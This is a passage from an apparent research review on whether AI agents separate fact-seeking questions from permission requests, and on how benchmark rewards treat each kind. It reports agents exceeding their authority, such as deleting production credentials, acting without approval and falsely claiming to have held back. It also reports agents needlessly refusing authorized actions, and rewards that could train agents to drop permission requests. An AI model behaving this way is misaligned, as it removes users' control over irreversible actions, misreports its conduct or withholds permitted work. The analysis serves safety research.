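Pochampally's experiment with the fixed yes bears most directly on whether agents distinguish information questions from permission requests. If agents ask only out of a general habit of pausing, they should be equally likely to act on a yes after either kind of question. If they know what they lack, they should act on a yes after a permission request but wait when they still need a fact.

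The agent acted in 97.5% of continuations after simple permission requests and 75.0% after mixed questions, which fits the second description. The rate was 65.0% when the agent had offered a choice between alternatives, which a yes doesn't settle. Of the 45 continuations in which the agent did not act, 20 ended with the agent asking for information. Some agents evidently noticed that they had permission but still lacked a fact.

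This evidence depends less on the students' opinions than the agreement scores do, because it compares what an agent asked for with what the agent did after getting only part of what it requested. But agents still acted after most mixed questions, so they may not apply the distinction reliably.

DelegationBench doesn't test the reverse case, in which the user supplies the fact but says nothing about permission. For example, an agent might ask what "old" means and whether it may delete the databases, and the developer might reply only "30 days". If the agent then deletes staging-2, it has treated an answer as an approval. Wang and colleagues guard against this mistake with an on-screen notice that an answer supplies only context.

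### When the rule is written down

Models did much better when the instructions contained an explicit rule. Pochampally gave three models 96 cases where a written rule determined whether the agent could act. One rule allowed the agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on cases where the agent should act and on cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. No model attempted an unauthorized action. All six wrong decisions were unnecessary questions, which the models asked because of details, such as a legal hold, that the rule did not mention.

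The three models also decided correctly every time at 17 decision points adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks, where the rules require the customer's confirmation before a change. So the earlier gaps appear when the user's words leave permission open, as "clear out" does, and don't come from a general inability to follow rules about permission. However, these tests counted any question as a correct stop, so an agent that asked for a fact it already had would have passed, as would one that asked for approval.

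A separate study of standing rules tested models from five families on 48 cases in which a rule either allowed an action or required approval for it. The models acted without required approval in only two of 600 attempts. But when the rule allowed the action, they were right in 73.5% of attempts, and most of the errors were unnecessary questions.

Three of the 12 templates behind the cases told the agent to send or change a message without showing it the text. Without those templates, the gap between the two conditions shrinks to two points. An agent that doesn't know what to write has a good reason to ask, so many of the "unnecessary" questions were probably sensible information questions rather than over-asking. The scoring counted them as failures to use permission the agent already had.

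Pochampally corrected the faulty templates for the part of the study that tested how agents respond to replies. After the user approved a message, GPT-OSS sent it in only 6 of 15 attempts and Claude in 10 of 15, and both asked again in the rest. By contrast, no model took the refused action in any of the 268 attempts in which the user said no, although those attempts used the original templates.

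Coding agents also do better when the user states what they are authorized to do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* with OverEager, a benchmark of ordinary requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its authority. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of trash and the only copy of some production credentials. Several agents deleted the credentials along with the trash.

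The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether the prompt included a block stating what the user consented to. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of the scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the block and 15.8% without it. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files.

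OverEager counts only unauthorized actions. An agent that asks which files are trash and an agent that asks permission to delete the credentials both score the same as one that leaves the credentials alone without asking. The benchmark shows that written authorization affects what agents do, but it does not show whether they can ask for it.

### Questions about the target, but not the danger

UnderSpecBench offers better evidence about what prompts a question. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 kinds of server and software maintenance, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. For each one, they kept the environment and the correct action the same and varied how clearly the instruction stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared production system,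 where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. They ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of agent software and model.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, which is what information questions are for, but they barely responded to the danger. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 42.0% of runs on contained systems and 47.1% on shared ones. Across all five combinations, agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

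Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent something to ask about, whereas danger involves "no missing fact". This assumes that the purpose of questions is to obtain facts. The user can also answer a request for permission, such as "May I delete this from production?", but the agents seldom seem to ask for it.

Their scoring has one category for questions, defined as clarification of the target, scope or intent, and none for permission requests. But miscounted permission requests can't explain the result. If agents had stopped to request permission on shared systems, they would have acted less often there, but they acted almost as often as elsewhere.

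The result is still not proof that agents under-ask whenever the danger rises. A user who clearly tells an agent to restart a production service has usually authorized it to do so, and stopping again would be over-asking. The researchers also switched off all confirmations in the agent software, and two of the three models were small ones. But the agents plainly made many mistakes. Of the runs in which they acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% involved the wrong target or went beyond the necessary scope. (The abstract describes these as shares of all runs, for which the correct range is 27.0% to 46.3%.)

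In DelegationBench's judging test, by contrast, most models became far more cautious when an action was costly or irreversible. This difference is consistent with the gap between how models judge actions and how they act, but the two benchmarks also used different models and tasks.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents on tasks where they have to act. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should complete one version and hold back from the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

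Liu and colleagues count either a refusal or a clarifying question as holding back, so their score combines responses that DelegationBench separates. They also report results by the reason for holding back, including a missing value and high stakes. Among pairs in which a model completed the safe version, it correctly held back on the other version 63% of the time when a value was missing and 52% when the stakes were high, averaged over the 17 models.

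Some models were much better at one than the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in 56.3% of the cases with a missing value but only 10.0% of those with high stakes, while GPT-5 did so in 60.6% and 74.4%. Each category had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried every task once, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek's 46-point gap is too large to dismiss and suggests that an agent can learn to notice missing facts without learning to stop before dangerous actions. However, a high-stakes action doesn't always lack permission, since a user can authorize it.

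The models were no more cautious when a task would change the environment. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. In 115 cases, or 2.6%, an agent falsely claimed in its final message to have held back. In most of these it had already taken the action, so the user would learn too late that it needed approval.

### Too bold or too cautious

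Tests disagree about which error is more common. In AuthorizationBench, from an anonymous paper under review, agents exceed their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. According to Pochampally, it has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, and agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. The benchmark measures only overstepping and doesn't separate permission requests from information questions, so it can't show which kind of asking goes with better behavior. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to OverEager that generates scenarios meant to provoke unauthorized actions, reports such actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

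*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found the opposite. It gave models 106 proposed workplace actions, many modeled on public incidents, along with all the evidence needed to decide whether each should go ahead. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorized actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones.

One pair of scenarios shows how this happens. In the first, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people by a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations correctly stopped it. In the second, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm that the notice is lawful and the records are right, but 24 of the 30 still stopped it. The models apparently reacted more to the resemblance to a known scandal than to the evidence that the problem had been resolved.

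The benchmark's creators wrote the labels. When they instead used the majority label from three other raters, the share of authorized actions wrongly held back rose to 41.1%, so the size of the error is less certain than its direction.

These results can all be right. Models judge an action somebody else has proposed in SteerBench-Work and in DelegationBench's first test, but they act themselves in OverEager and UnderSpecBench. The same model might therefore block a colleague's authorized deletion and later carry out an unauthorized one of its own. But the difference between judging and acting may not fully explain the results, because SteerBench-Work supplies clear evidence of authorization, while OverEager and UnderSpecBench often leave the user's intent vague.

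The harness also affects how often a model oversteps or asks. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks on average than the other agents, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software and 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. Pochampally found no clear effect from offering an ask_user tool instead of a question format, but that test used explicit rules, which the models already followed almost perfectly.

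SteerBench-Work could have helped to separate the two kinds of asking, because each model states whether it is asking for clarification, approval or a decision from someone more senior. But Serdar and Mertayak score all three as holding the action. The scenarios contain every fact the agent needs, so a request for clarification is a different mistake from a needless request for approval. A model that asked "Which recipient?" when the scenario named the recipient would get the same score as one that asked "May I send this?" after the user had already said yes.

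## What existing rewards pay for each kind of asking

In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more questions when the target was unclear but barely more when the action was dangerous. Most published rewards for asking would train an agent to behave in just this way. (The companies behind those agents haven't published their training rewards, so this is a resemblance, not an explanation.)

To compare the rewards on the staging task, suppose the developer has given the 30-day cut-off and the agent has read the logs, so it knows that staging-2 and staging-3 must be deleted. A company rule requires approval for permanent deletions, and the developer hasn't given it yet. The agent asks, "May I permanently delete staging-2 and staging-3?" Each reward's score for this request is inferred from its formula. Only one of the papers scored anything similar, a single confirmation in a shopping task.

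### PPP: rewarding questions that are easy to answer

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, score a question by how much effort it demands from the user. They call their method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization. They took tasks with complete instructions and had a language model shorten them, in the coding tasks from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent receives the short version and the user simulator keeps the full one. When the agent asks something, the simulator puts the question in one of three classes:

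- Low effort: the full instructions contain the answer.
- Medium effort: they don't, so the user thinks about it and replies "I don't know".
- High effort: the user would have to do extra work, such as reading the code.

The reward for an attempt is

R = task score + 0.05 (if every question was low-effort) − 0.1 × medium-effort questions − 0.5 × high-effort questions + preference term

The preference term depends on how the simulated user likes to be asked. In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues varied the bonus and the penalties.

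| Reward for asking | Questions | Good questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.4% |
| Penalties only | 0.806 | 0.722 | 89.6% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.7% |

The penalties removed about 96% of the poor questions, but also 70% of the good ones. The bonus brought some good questions back without adding poor ones. After full training, the agent asked at least one question in every coding task with vague instructions, up from half of them, and still seldom asked when the instructions were complete. In a study, 33 programmers judged the number of questions "about right" in 79% of sessions. The trained agent asked them more high-effort questions than the untrained one did, so the simulator's measure of effort doesn't fully match people's.

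None of this training involved asking for permission. The agent learned to search a read-only copy of the code for the functions that needed changing, or to search a collection of documents, and neither task requires approval.

In the staging task, the reward for a permission request would depend on what the hidden instructions contain. If they include the developer's approval, the request is low-effort and qualifies for the 0.05 bonus. If they don't mention approval, the simulator replies "I don't know" and the agent loses 0.1, even if the request was necessary.

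The bonus has no effect when the agent does the job perfectly, because the training limits each attempt's reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. An agent that asks permission and deletes the right databases earns 1.05, which is reduced to 1, the same reward an agent gets for deleting them without asking. At best, a permission request leaves the reward for a successful attempt unchanged.

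The preference term can make the result much worse. One simulated user dislikes questions, and asking that user anything subtracts 1, as much as the whole job is worth. Another answers questions only at the beginning, and any later question also subtracts 1, which would penalize a well-timed permission request. An agent trained on these users has no way to learn that a user can dislike interruptions without authorizing a deletion.

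In its evaluation, PPP counts silence against the agent by classing a session as high-effort if the agent asked nothing and got a vague task wrong. This rule does not penalize an agent that deletes the right databases without authorization, because the agent got the task right.

### How much information a yes contains

Other rewards pay for information, meaning how much a reply reduces uncertainty. If the user will say yes with probability p, the average information in the reply, in bits, is

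H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose the agent asks "30 days or 90?" and considers both equally likely. The reply carries 1 bit. Now suppose it asks permission and expects a yes with 97% probability. The reply carries

0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.19 bits

On average, the permission request yields about a fifth as many bits as the information question. Most of its 0.19 bits come from refusals, which are rare but yield 5.06 bits each. When the developer agrees, as usual, the agent learns only 0.044 bits, less than a twentieth of what it learns from "30 days". If the agent is 99.5% confident that the developer will agree, the average falls to about 0.05 bits.

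These figures are the same whether or not a backup exists, because H depends only on the probabilities. A reward for information alone leaves out the loss L from a wrong deletion, which the threshold for the value of information includes.

### Scoring a question by how much it reveals of the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used such a reward to train a clarifier, a small model that works alongside the agent. After the agent makes a tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user one question or stays silent. The researchers have a written statement of what the user really wants, and the clarifier's reward is

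R = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability of the goal before the question

The averages are over the tokens, or word pieces, in the statement. Staying silent earns 0.

Training made the clarifier much more selective, cutting its questions on τ-bench from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Adding the trained clarifier to five agents raised their average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. The size of this gain is uncertain because most of it came from the airline domain, which has only 50 tasks.

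The clarifier had first learned to keep asking whether there was anything to add, because the usual user simulator is so cooperative that it revealed another detail each time. Deng and colleagues switched to a stricter simulator that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." or "Just do what I asked." This fixed the problem for information questions, but in reply to a vague permission request, "Just do what I asked" would sound like approval for whatever the agent plans to do.

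The paper's example of a useless question is the closest any of these papers comes to testing a permission request. A customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers, and the agent doesn't yet know how the customer will pay. If the agent asks for the payment method, it gets a gift card number and a reward of 0.65. If it asks whether the customer still wants to go ahead, it gets a yes and a reward of −0.05.

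The low score is fair here, since the agent couldn't yet describe the exact exchange. But the score would probably still be low once it could. If the conversation already contains the order, the shoes and the gift card number, the customer's yes makes the goal statement hardly any more predictable. The retail rules of τ-bench still require that confirmation before a change.

A reward of −0.05 discourages a permission request as strongly as a larger penalty would, because training compares each candidate output with others from the same point in the conversation and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose the clarifier produces eight candidates, four that stay silent and receive 0 and four that request permission and receive −0.05. The mean is −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 for silence and −1 for asking.

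The clarifier also runs too late to ask permission for the call it has just seen. In one failure that Deng and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The clarifier asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total cost, but only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The price was within budget, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that the customer must confirm first. The reward measures only whether a question resolves a real ambiguity, and the clarifier's question did.

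### CIGAsk: a bonus that depends on a label

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, combine information gain with a label that marks whether a question was called for. They trained their model, CIGAsk, to answer questions about material such as financial tables, with the option of asking the user something first. Its reward is

R = accuracy of the answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus

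The information gain is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer after the user's reply, as measured by a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), and limited to between −0.5 and 2 nats. The bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the user's query as ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
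|---|---|---|
| Query labeled ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Query labeled clear | −0.30 | 0 |

By removing parts of the reward, Li and colleagues showed what each part does.

| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Accuracy and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Accuracy and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
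| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the differences in how often the model asks are large. The labels were the main reason the model asked, while information gain mainly made its questions more useful. A model that seldom asks seldom receives the information-gain reward, because only questions it actually asks can earn it. Any bonus for permission requests would have the same limit, since an agent that never makes one during training can't learn that they are rewarded.

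In the staging case, nothing about the instruction is ambiguous, so the label would be "clear" and asking would cost 0.30. If the agent expects a yes with 97% probability and gets it, the information gain is 0.03 nats, which adds 0.009. The request therefore changes the reward by about −0.29. A refusal would be worth 3.5 nats, but the limit reduces this to 2, which adds 0.60 and brings the change to +0.30. On average, requesting permission costs the agent about 0.27. By comparison, asking "30 days or 90?" when both are equally likely, and the query is labeled ambiguous, adds about 0.51. (The training method rescales the information gain separately from the rest, so these totals give the direction of the incentive better than its exact strength.)

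### PACT: four cases

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on a label alone. Its simulated household robot helps people over several days. Before acting, it can ask what the person is trying to do or what help they need with it. The main version uses reinforcement learning and gives each decision one of four rewards, where c is the penalty for asking a question.

| | Robot asks | Robot acts without asking |
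|---|---|---|
| Question needed | 1 − c | −1 |
| Question not needed | −c | 1 |

He and colleagues describe the penalty for an unnecessary question as mild. But a robot that asks unnecessarily also misses the reward of 1 for acting correctly. With c = 0.1, the unnecessary question leaves it 1.1 worse off, while failing to ask a necessary one leaves it 1.9 worse off. If r is the probability that a question is needed, asking is worth r − c on average and acting is worth 1 − 2r. The robot should therefore ask when

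r > (1 + c) / 3

or about 37% with c = 0.1.

A judge decides whether a question was needed by checking the robot's choices against what the simulated person wanted. If the robot had already chosen an acceptable intention, task and object, the question was unnecessary. For example, if the robot correctly works out that a person wants a box of old letters thrown away, asking "May I throw these away?" would earn −0.1, while throwing them away without asking would earn 1. A question about the staging databases would also count as unnecessary, since the agent has identified the right ones.

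In the experiments, the trained robot often asked a lot at first, then asked less or settled at a steady rate as it built up a history. It kept its task accuracy high while asking less often than the version prompted with examples, which asked the most. This pattern is good for information questions but not for permission requests.

The measure that He and colleagues use to compare robots has the same bias. They divide accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 if it never asks and 0.75 if it makes a necessary permission request at every fifth step.

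### IACM-RL: questions about missing arguments

A training set can also determine in advance when the agent should ask a question. *IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to handle users who change their minds, interrupt themselves or leave things out. Its data generator turns a complete sequence of tool calls into a conversation. To make clarification necessary, the generator removes a required argument or has the user open with a vague fragment.

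The generator also records which tools and arguments the agent should end up with, and a rule-based reward uses this record as its target. In the staging case, the call to delete the two databases has all its arguments. The record would contain the deletion but no permission request before it, so a reward based on the record would not credit one.

This generator could be adapted to permission requests with little work. A developer could make approval a required argument of the deletion tool, for instance a code that only the user can give. The generator could then leave the code out, just as it leaves out a date or an address. Because an agent can invent an argument, the reward would have to check that the code came from the user and was meant for this deletion.

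### Charging for unauthorized action

The table compares two attempts at the staging task under the three rewards whose formulas allow the comparison. Both attempts delete the right databases, but only one asks the developer for permission first, and the developer says yes. The comparison sets the task reward to 1 in PPP and CIGAsk, sets c to 0.1 in PACT, and omits PPP's preference term. The last column shows how large u, the penalty for acting without authorization, must be before asking gets a higher reward than not asking.

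| Reward | Asks, then deletes | Deletes without asking | u needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP, approval in the hidden instructions | 1 | 1 | Any |
| PPP, approval not mentioned | 0.9 | 1 | More than 0.1 |
| CIGAsk | 0.71 | 1 | More than 0.29 |
| PACT | −0.1 | 1 | More than 1.1 |

Without u, the agent never gains by requesting permission, and in three of the four rows it loses. All these rewards define a good question by something the agent doesn't know, whether that is a line in the hidden instructions, the meaning of a query or what a person wants, so an agent that has every fact can't earn anything by asking for permission. The same is true of CLEAT, which compares attempts that ask with attempts that proceed, when its score covers only the result.

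A penalty for unauthorized action would close the gap, but it has to be scaled to the rest of the reward. A penalty of 1 is more than enough in PPP and CIGAsk but too small in PACT, where the robot loses a full point for each question the judge considers unnecessary.

PPP also limits penalties by not letting any attempt score below 0, so an agent that deletes the databases without authorization can score no lower than one that honestly fails the task. Making u infinite would require removing that limit or blocking the action in the harness.

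Deng and colleagues train the clarifier but not the agent, which makes the unauthorized calls. A penalty for those calls would help only if it applied to the agent, or if the clarifier saw each call before it ran.

### Changing what counts as needed

A trainer could instead keep the formula and change the label, which would be easiest with PACT. The judge would mark a question as needed if the robot's choice was wrong or unauthorized. Asking permission in the staging case would then earn 0.9, and deleting without asking would earn −1.

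He and colleagues also tested a version that learns when to defer to the person. Its training loss has one penalty for asking and another for acting wrongly without asking. Here too, the trainer could count unauthorized actions as errors and penalize them more than ordinary mistakes.

CIGAsk's bonus could also cover permission if the label "ambiguous" became "ambiguous or unauthorized". A permission request would then earn slightly more than 0.30, and acting without asking would incur a 0.30 penalty. However, the bonus goes to any attempt that contains at least one question, so an agent could ask "Which databases do you mean?", collect the bonus and delete them without approval. To prevent this, the label would have to specify which kind of question was needed, and the scoring program would have to recognize it. With those changes, CIGAsk would nearly have separate rewards for information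 questions and permission requests. PACT has less of this problem because it already labels questions about the person's intention separately from questions about the task, and permission could become a third stage.

Relabeling doesn't work for the other rewards because they have no label for whether a question was needed. In PPP, the trainer could write the user's decision into the hidden instructions. The agent would then avoid the 0.1 penalty for requesting permission, but the reward would not penalize it for failing to ask.

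Adding "I approve the deletion" to the goal statement in Deng and colleagues' reward would achieve even less. If the model already expects a yes with 97% probability, getting one raises the log-probability of that statement by about 0.03 nats. Averaged over a 40-token statement, the gain is less than 0.001 nats per token, and it would shrink further as the model learned that users usually agree.

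Permission labels need different data from ambiguity labels. CIGAsk needs one label per query, because a query is either ambiguous or not when the user asks it. Authorization depends on the exact action and when the agent takes it. For each consequential action, the data would have to show whether the user has the authority to approve it, whether the task, a standing rule or an earlier reply already authorizes it, and whether anything has changed since. Wang and colleagues' Authorization Closure Graph keeps most of these records for airline and retail tasks, but people would still have to label instructions like "clear out".

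The training tasks would also have to vary whether the agent needs permission while keeping the facts the same. In one version of the staging task, the company rule would require approval. In the other, the developer would have used their authority to waive the rule. If training used only the first version, an agent could earn full reward by asking before every deletion. The simulated developer would also have to refuse sometimes, and the scoring program would have to accept an untouched database as correct after a refusal.

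Relabeling the existing examples would not supply all this. PPP's training tasks and CIGAsk's question-answering contain no actions that would need approval. PACT's robot handles people's belongings, and τ-bench has consequential actions and written rules about confirming them, so these two are more natural places to start.

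## Whether learning one kind of asking changes the other

Most published rewards for asking train agents to ask information questions but not to request permission. An agent trained on one of these rewards will still face actions that need approval, and whether it asks first depends on what carries over from its training. Leaving permission requests out of the reward may do little harm if practice at asking "30 days or 90?" also makes the agent more likely to ask before a deletion, but it is dangerous if that practice makes the agent less likely to ask.

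### From databases to software and back

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at asking carries over from one subject to another. The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half require changes to real software, and half require a database query in SQL. In each task, annotators removed or obscured several necessary pieces of information, such as the time limit for a "quick" pit stop in a motor-racing database. The agent discovers most of these gaps only after it starts work, and it can't complete a task without filling all of them.

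The agent can call the ask_human tool. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Strong models used the tool badly. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the SQL tasks at least once in three tries when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask.

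Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, separately on each domain, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing. The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.3 × questions that hit a gap − 0.1 × other questions + gaps found / gaps in the task

If the agent asks again about a gap it has already filled, that question counts among the others. The formula has no separate term for finishing the task.

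After training, a larger share of the agent's questions addressed a gap, its questions covered more of the gaps, and it completed more of the test tasks. The model trained only on SQL also asked better questions about software, and the model trained only on software asked better questions about SQL, with smaller gains. The paper charts these gains but doesn't give the numbers. Each test set has only 30 tasks, so each task accounts for more than three percentage points of the completion rate, and the direction of the gains is more reliable than their size.

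Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than tricks that work only for SQL or only for software. That may be right, but the result doesn't show transfer from information questions to permission requests, because the agent lacks a fact in both domains. A request such as "May I permanently delete staging-2?" doesn't ask about any of the listed gaps, so it would presumably get "irrelevant question" and a 0.1 penalty.

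A trainer also couldn't just add approval to the list. A gap qualifies for the benchmark only if the agent can't guess the missing information, and approval is easy to guess when the user nearly always gives it. Agents that can't ask must also fail the task, and a missing approval would make them fail only if the scoring checked for it.

Two other studies suggest that skill at information questions carries over to new tasks. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) tested a model trained to ask questions on simulated retail and airline customer service. The share of its questions that found a record the task needed was 18.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than for the same model without the training, and it asked slightly fewer questions. Li and colleagues gave CIGAsk, the model that got a bonus for asking about ambiguous queries, general-knowledge questions from two benchmarks it had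 not seen in training. It asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of them, so the bonus did not make it ask about everything.

### StateAlign: five states, none without permission

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *StateAlign*, trained agents on a wider range of decisions. They edited recorded conversations between users and tool-using agents to produce five states:

- The agent has everything it needs and should call the tool.
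- A value that only the user knows is missing, and the agent should ask for it.
- A value is missing that another tool can supply, and the agent should look it up.
- No available tool can do the job, and the agent should decline.
- The job is done, and the agent should stop.

The training set has about 30,000 examples. More than half are paired with another that differs in one condition and calls for a different move, so the agent can't do well by always asking or always acting.

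Before training, the researchers tested how Qwen3-8B handled a missing value. The model mentioned the gap in its written reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user about it in only 65%. Its main weakness was evidently failing to act on what it had noticed. In one case, it concluded that it should ask for a phone number, then called the tool with a made-up one.

The reward has two parts. The first is for completing the task. It falls by a fifth for each step before the tool call, halves if the agent makes unnecessary calls, and is zero if the agent calls the tool before getting a missing value. The second part scores the response token by token. A fixed copy of the original model estimates how likely each token would be in the actual state and in its partner, and the token's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, limited to between −1 and 1. When the phone number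 is missing, words that acknowledge this score well, while words that assume a number score badly, even within the same response.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user, having noticed a missing value | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| Looks up a value that a tool can supply | 75.2% | 88.2% |
| Chooses the right tool when nothing is missing | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Multi-turn tasks with a missing value | 37.9% | 48.8% |
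| Multi-turn tasks with a missing tool | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Invents a tool call when no tool exists | 59.8% | 56.1% |

The agent asked more when it lacked a value and hardly changed when it had one, which is the pattern a trainer wants. (The lookup figures are less telling because their examples came from the training pool.)

None of the five states covers missing authorization. If the agent has the facts and the tool, the correct move is to call the tool, whatever the tool does. A permission request in that state would delay the call by a step, so it would earn at most 0.8 instead of 1. The annotation rules for the training set in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follow the same logic. Annotators have four choices: call a tool, request information, answer directly or say that the task is impossible. They should not use an information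 request as a cautious fallback, and should choose the tool call once the agent has "sufficient information to act". If an agent knows which staging databases to delete but has no approval, the label would therefore be "call the tool".

One of Lu and colleagues' examples comes close to a permission request. A user wants a car's engine started, and the tool returns an error because the doors are unlocked. The untrained model reports the problem and asks whether to lock them. The trained model locks the doors, retries, learns that it also has to press the brake pedal, does so and starts the engine. The researchers count this as better recovery from errors, which is surely right in this case, since locking the doors is easy to undo and serves the user's request. But if the command to delete staging-2 failed because somebody had switched on deletion protection, an agent with the same habit might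 switch the protection off and try again. A single example can't show that the training made the model less likely to ask permission in general, but it does show that dropping such a question can count as progress on a benchmark.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained an agent on one kind of asking and tested it on the other. BlueLM-GUI is trained on both, with separate actions for each, but the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives a single success rate on its benchmark, which can't show whether learning one kind helped or hurt the other. *VeriOS* (2025) uses one ASK action for every situation its agent judges untrustworthy. Its agent also has to act on the user's reply instead of asking again, so after learning that "old" means 30 days, it could not immediately ask permission to delete.

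Safety training can apparently lead agents to ask for approval. In *RUBAS* (2026), an agent trained with safety criteria asked for confirmation when told to "clear unnecessary files", while most of the comparison agents deleted files. The instruction leaves open both which files are unnecessary and whether the agent may delete them, so this case doesn't show which of the two the agent had learned to notice.

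Without direct evidence, we can only infer the likely effects from the rewards. There are at least three such effects, and they are not all in the same direction.

### A shared penalty could suppress permission requests

Suppose a trainer applies HiL-Bench's reward to the staging task. The list contains one gap, the meaning of "old". A company rule requires approval for permanent deletions, but the reward doesn't check for approval. The simulated user always wanted staging-2 and staging-3 deleted, so asking permission never prevents a mistake. The table shows four attempts and the advantages GRPO would assign by comparing them.

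| Attempt | Questions | Gaps found | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the cut-off, requests permission, deletes | 0.3 − 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.92 |
| Asks for the cut-off, deletes | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | +1.07 |
| Guesses the cut-off, requests permission, deletes | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.07 |
| Guesses the cut-off, deletes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.92 |

At this stage, training mostly reinforces asking the information question, which raises the advantage by about 2, while the permission request lowers it by only 0.15. But suppose the agent has learned to ask for the cut-off every time and still requests permission in half of its attempts. The reward is then 1.2 with a permission request and 1.3 without one, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Requesting permission now has an advantage of −1 and skipping it has an advantage of +1, a gap 13 times as large as before. Permission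 requests could therefore survive early training and disappear once the agent asks good information questions, which is also when its scores look best.

The simulated human adds to this problem because it never answers yes or no. An agent that requests permission, gets the reply "irrelevant question" and deletes the databases anyway gets no further penalty, so it could learn to treat any reply as approval.

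HiL-Bench itself probably creates little of this pressure, because an agent that writes a query or edits code in a test environment seldom needs approval. The problem would arise if a developer used the same reward for tasks that involve deletions and payments. Existing results make this plausible. In PPP, penalties meant for poor questions also removed most of the good ones. In *RLVP* (2026), agents rewarded only for the outcome solved their tasks but, in nearly every episode, broke rules that did not affect the outcome, such as the requirement to check a precondition before acting.

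*RLVP* also reports that a penalty for breaking those rules brought violations close to zero, while the agents kept a high success rate and took about as many actions as before. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that could score higher by crossing limits stated in their instructions. Rewarding the task alone could make the agents more likely to cross those limits. With a penalty for violations, they complied more and did more authorized work than the untrained model. Neither experiment involved asking a user for approval, but they suggest that a trainer can penalize the unauthorized deletion and need not remove the penalty for permission requests.

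### A shared bonus could breed routine questions

Rewards can also make asking too attractive. Under HiL-Bench's formula, a question in a task with four gaps gains 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 if it hits a new gap and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. If h is the chance of a hit, asking pays when

0.55h > 0.1(1 − h)

or whenever h is above about 15%. An agent could ask five useless questions for every good one and still come out ahead. "Irrelevant question" at least limits the harm, because an agent can't collect the bonus without finding a real gap.

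If the bonus also covered permission requests and the scoring program didn't check what they named, the agent could earn it more easily by asking "Shall I proceed?" That question fits any task and requires no understanding of it, and a yes gives the agent no facts. The agent might stop asking what "old" means and instead guess 30 days, leaving the developer to object. Generic permission requests would also add to approval fatigue.

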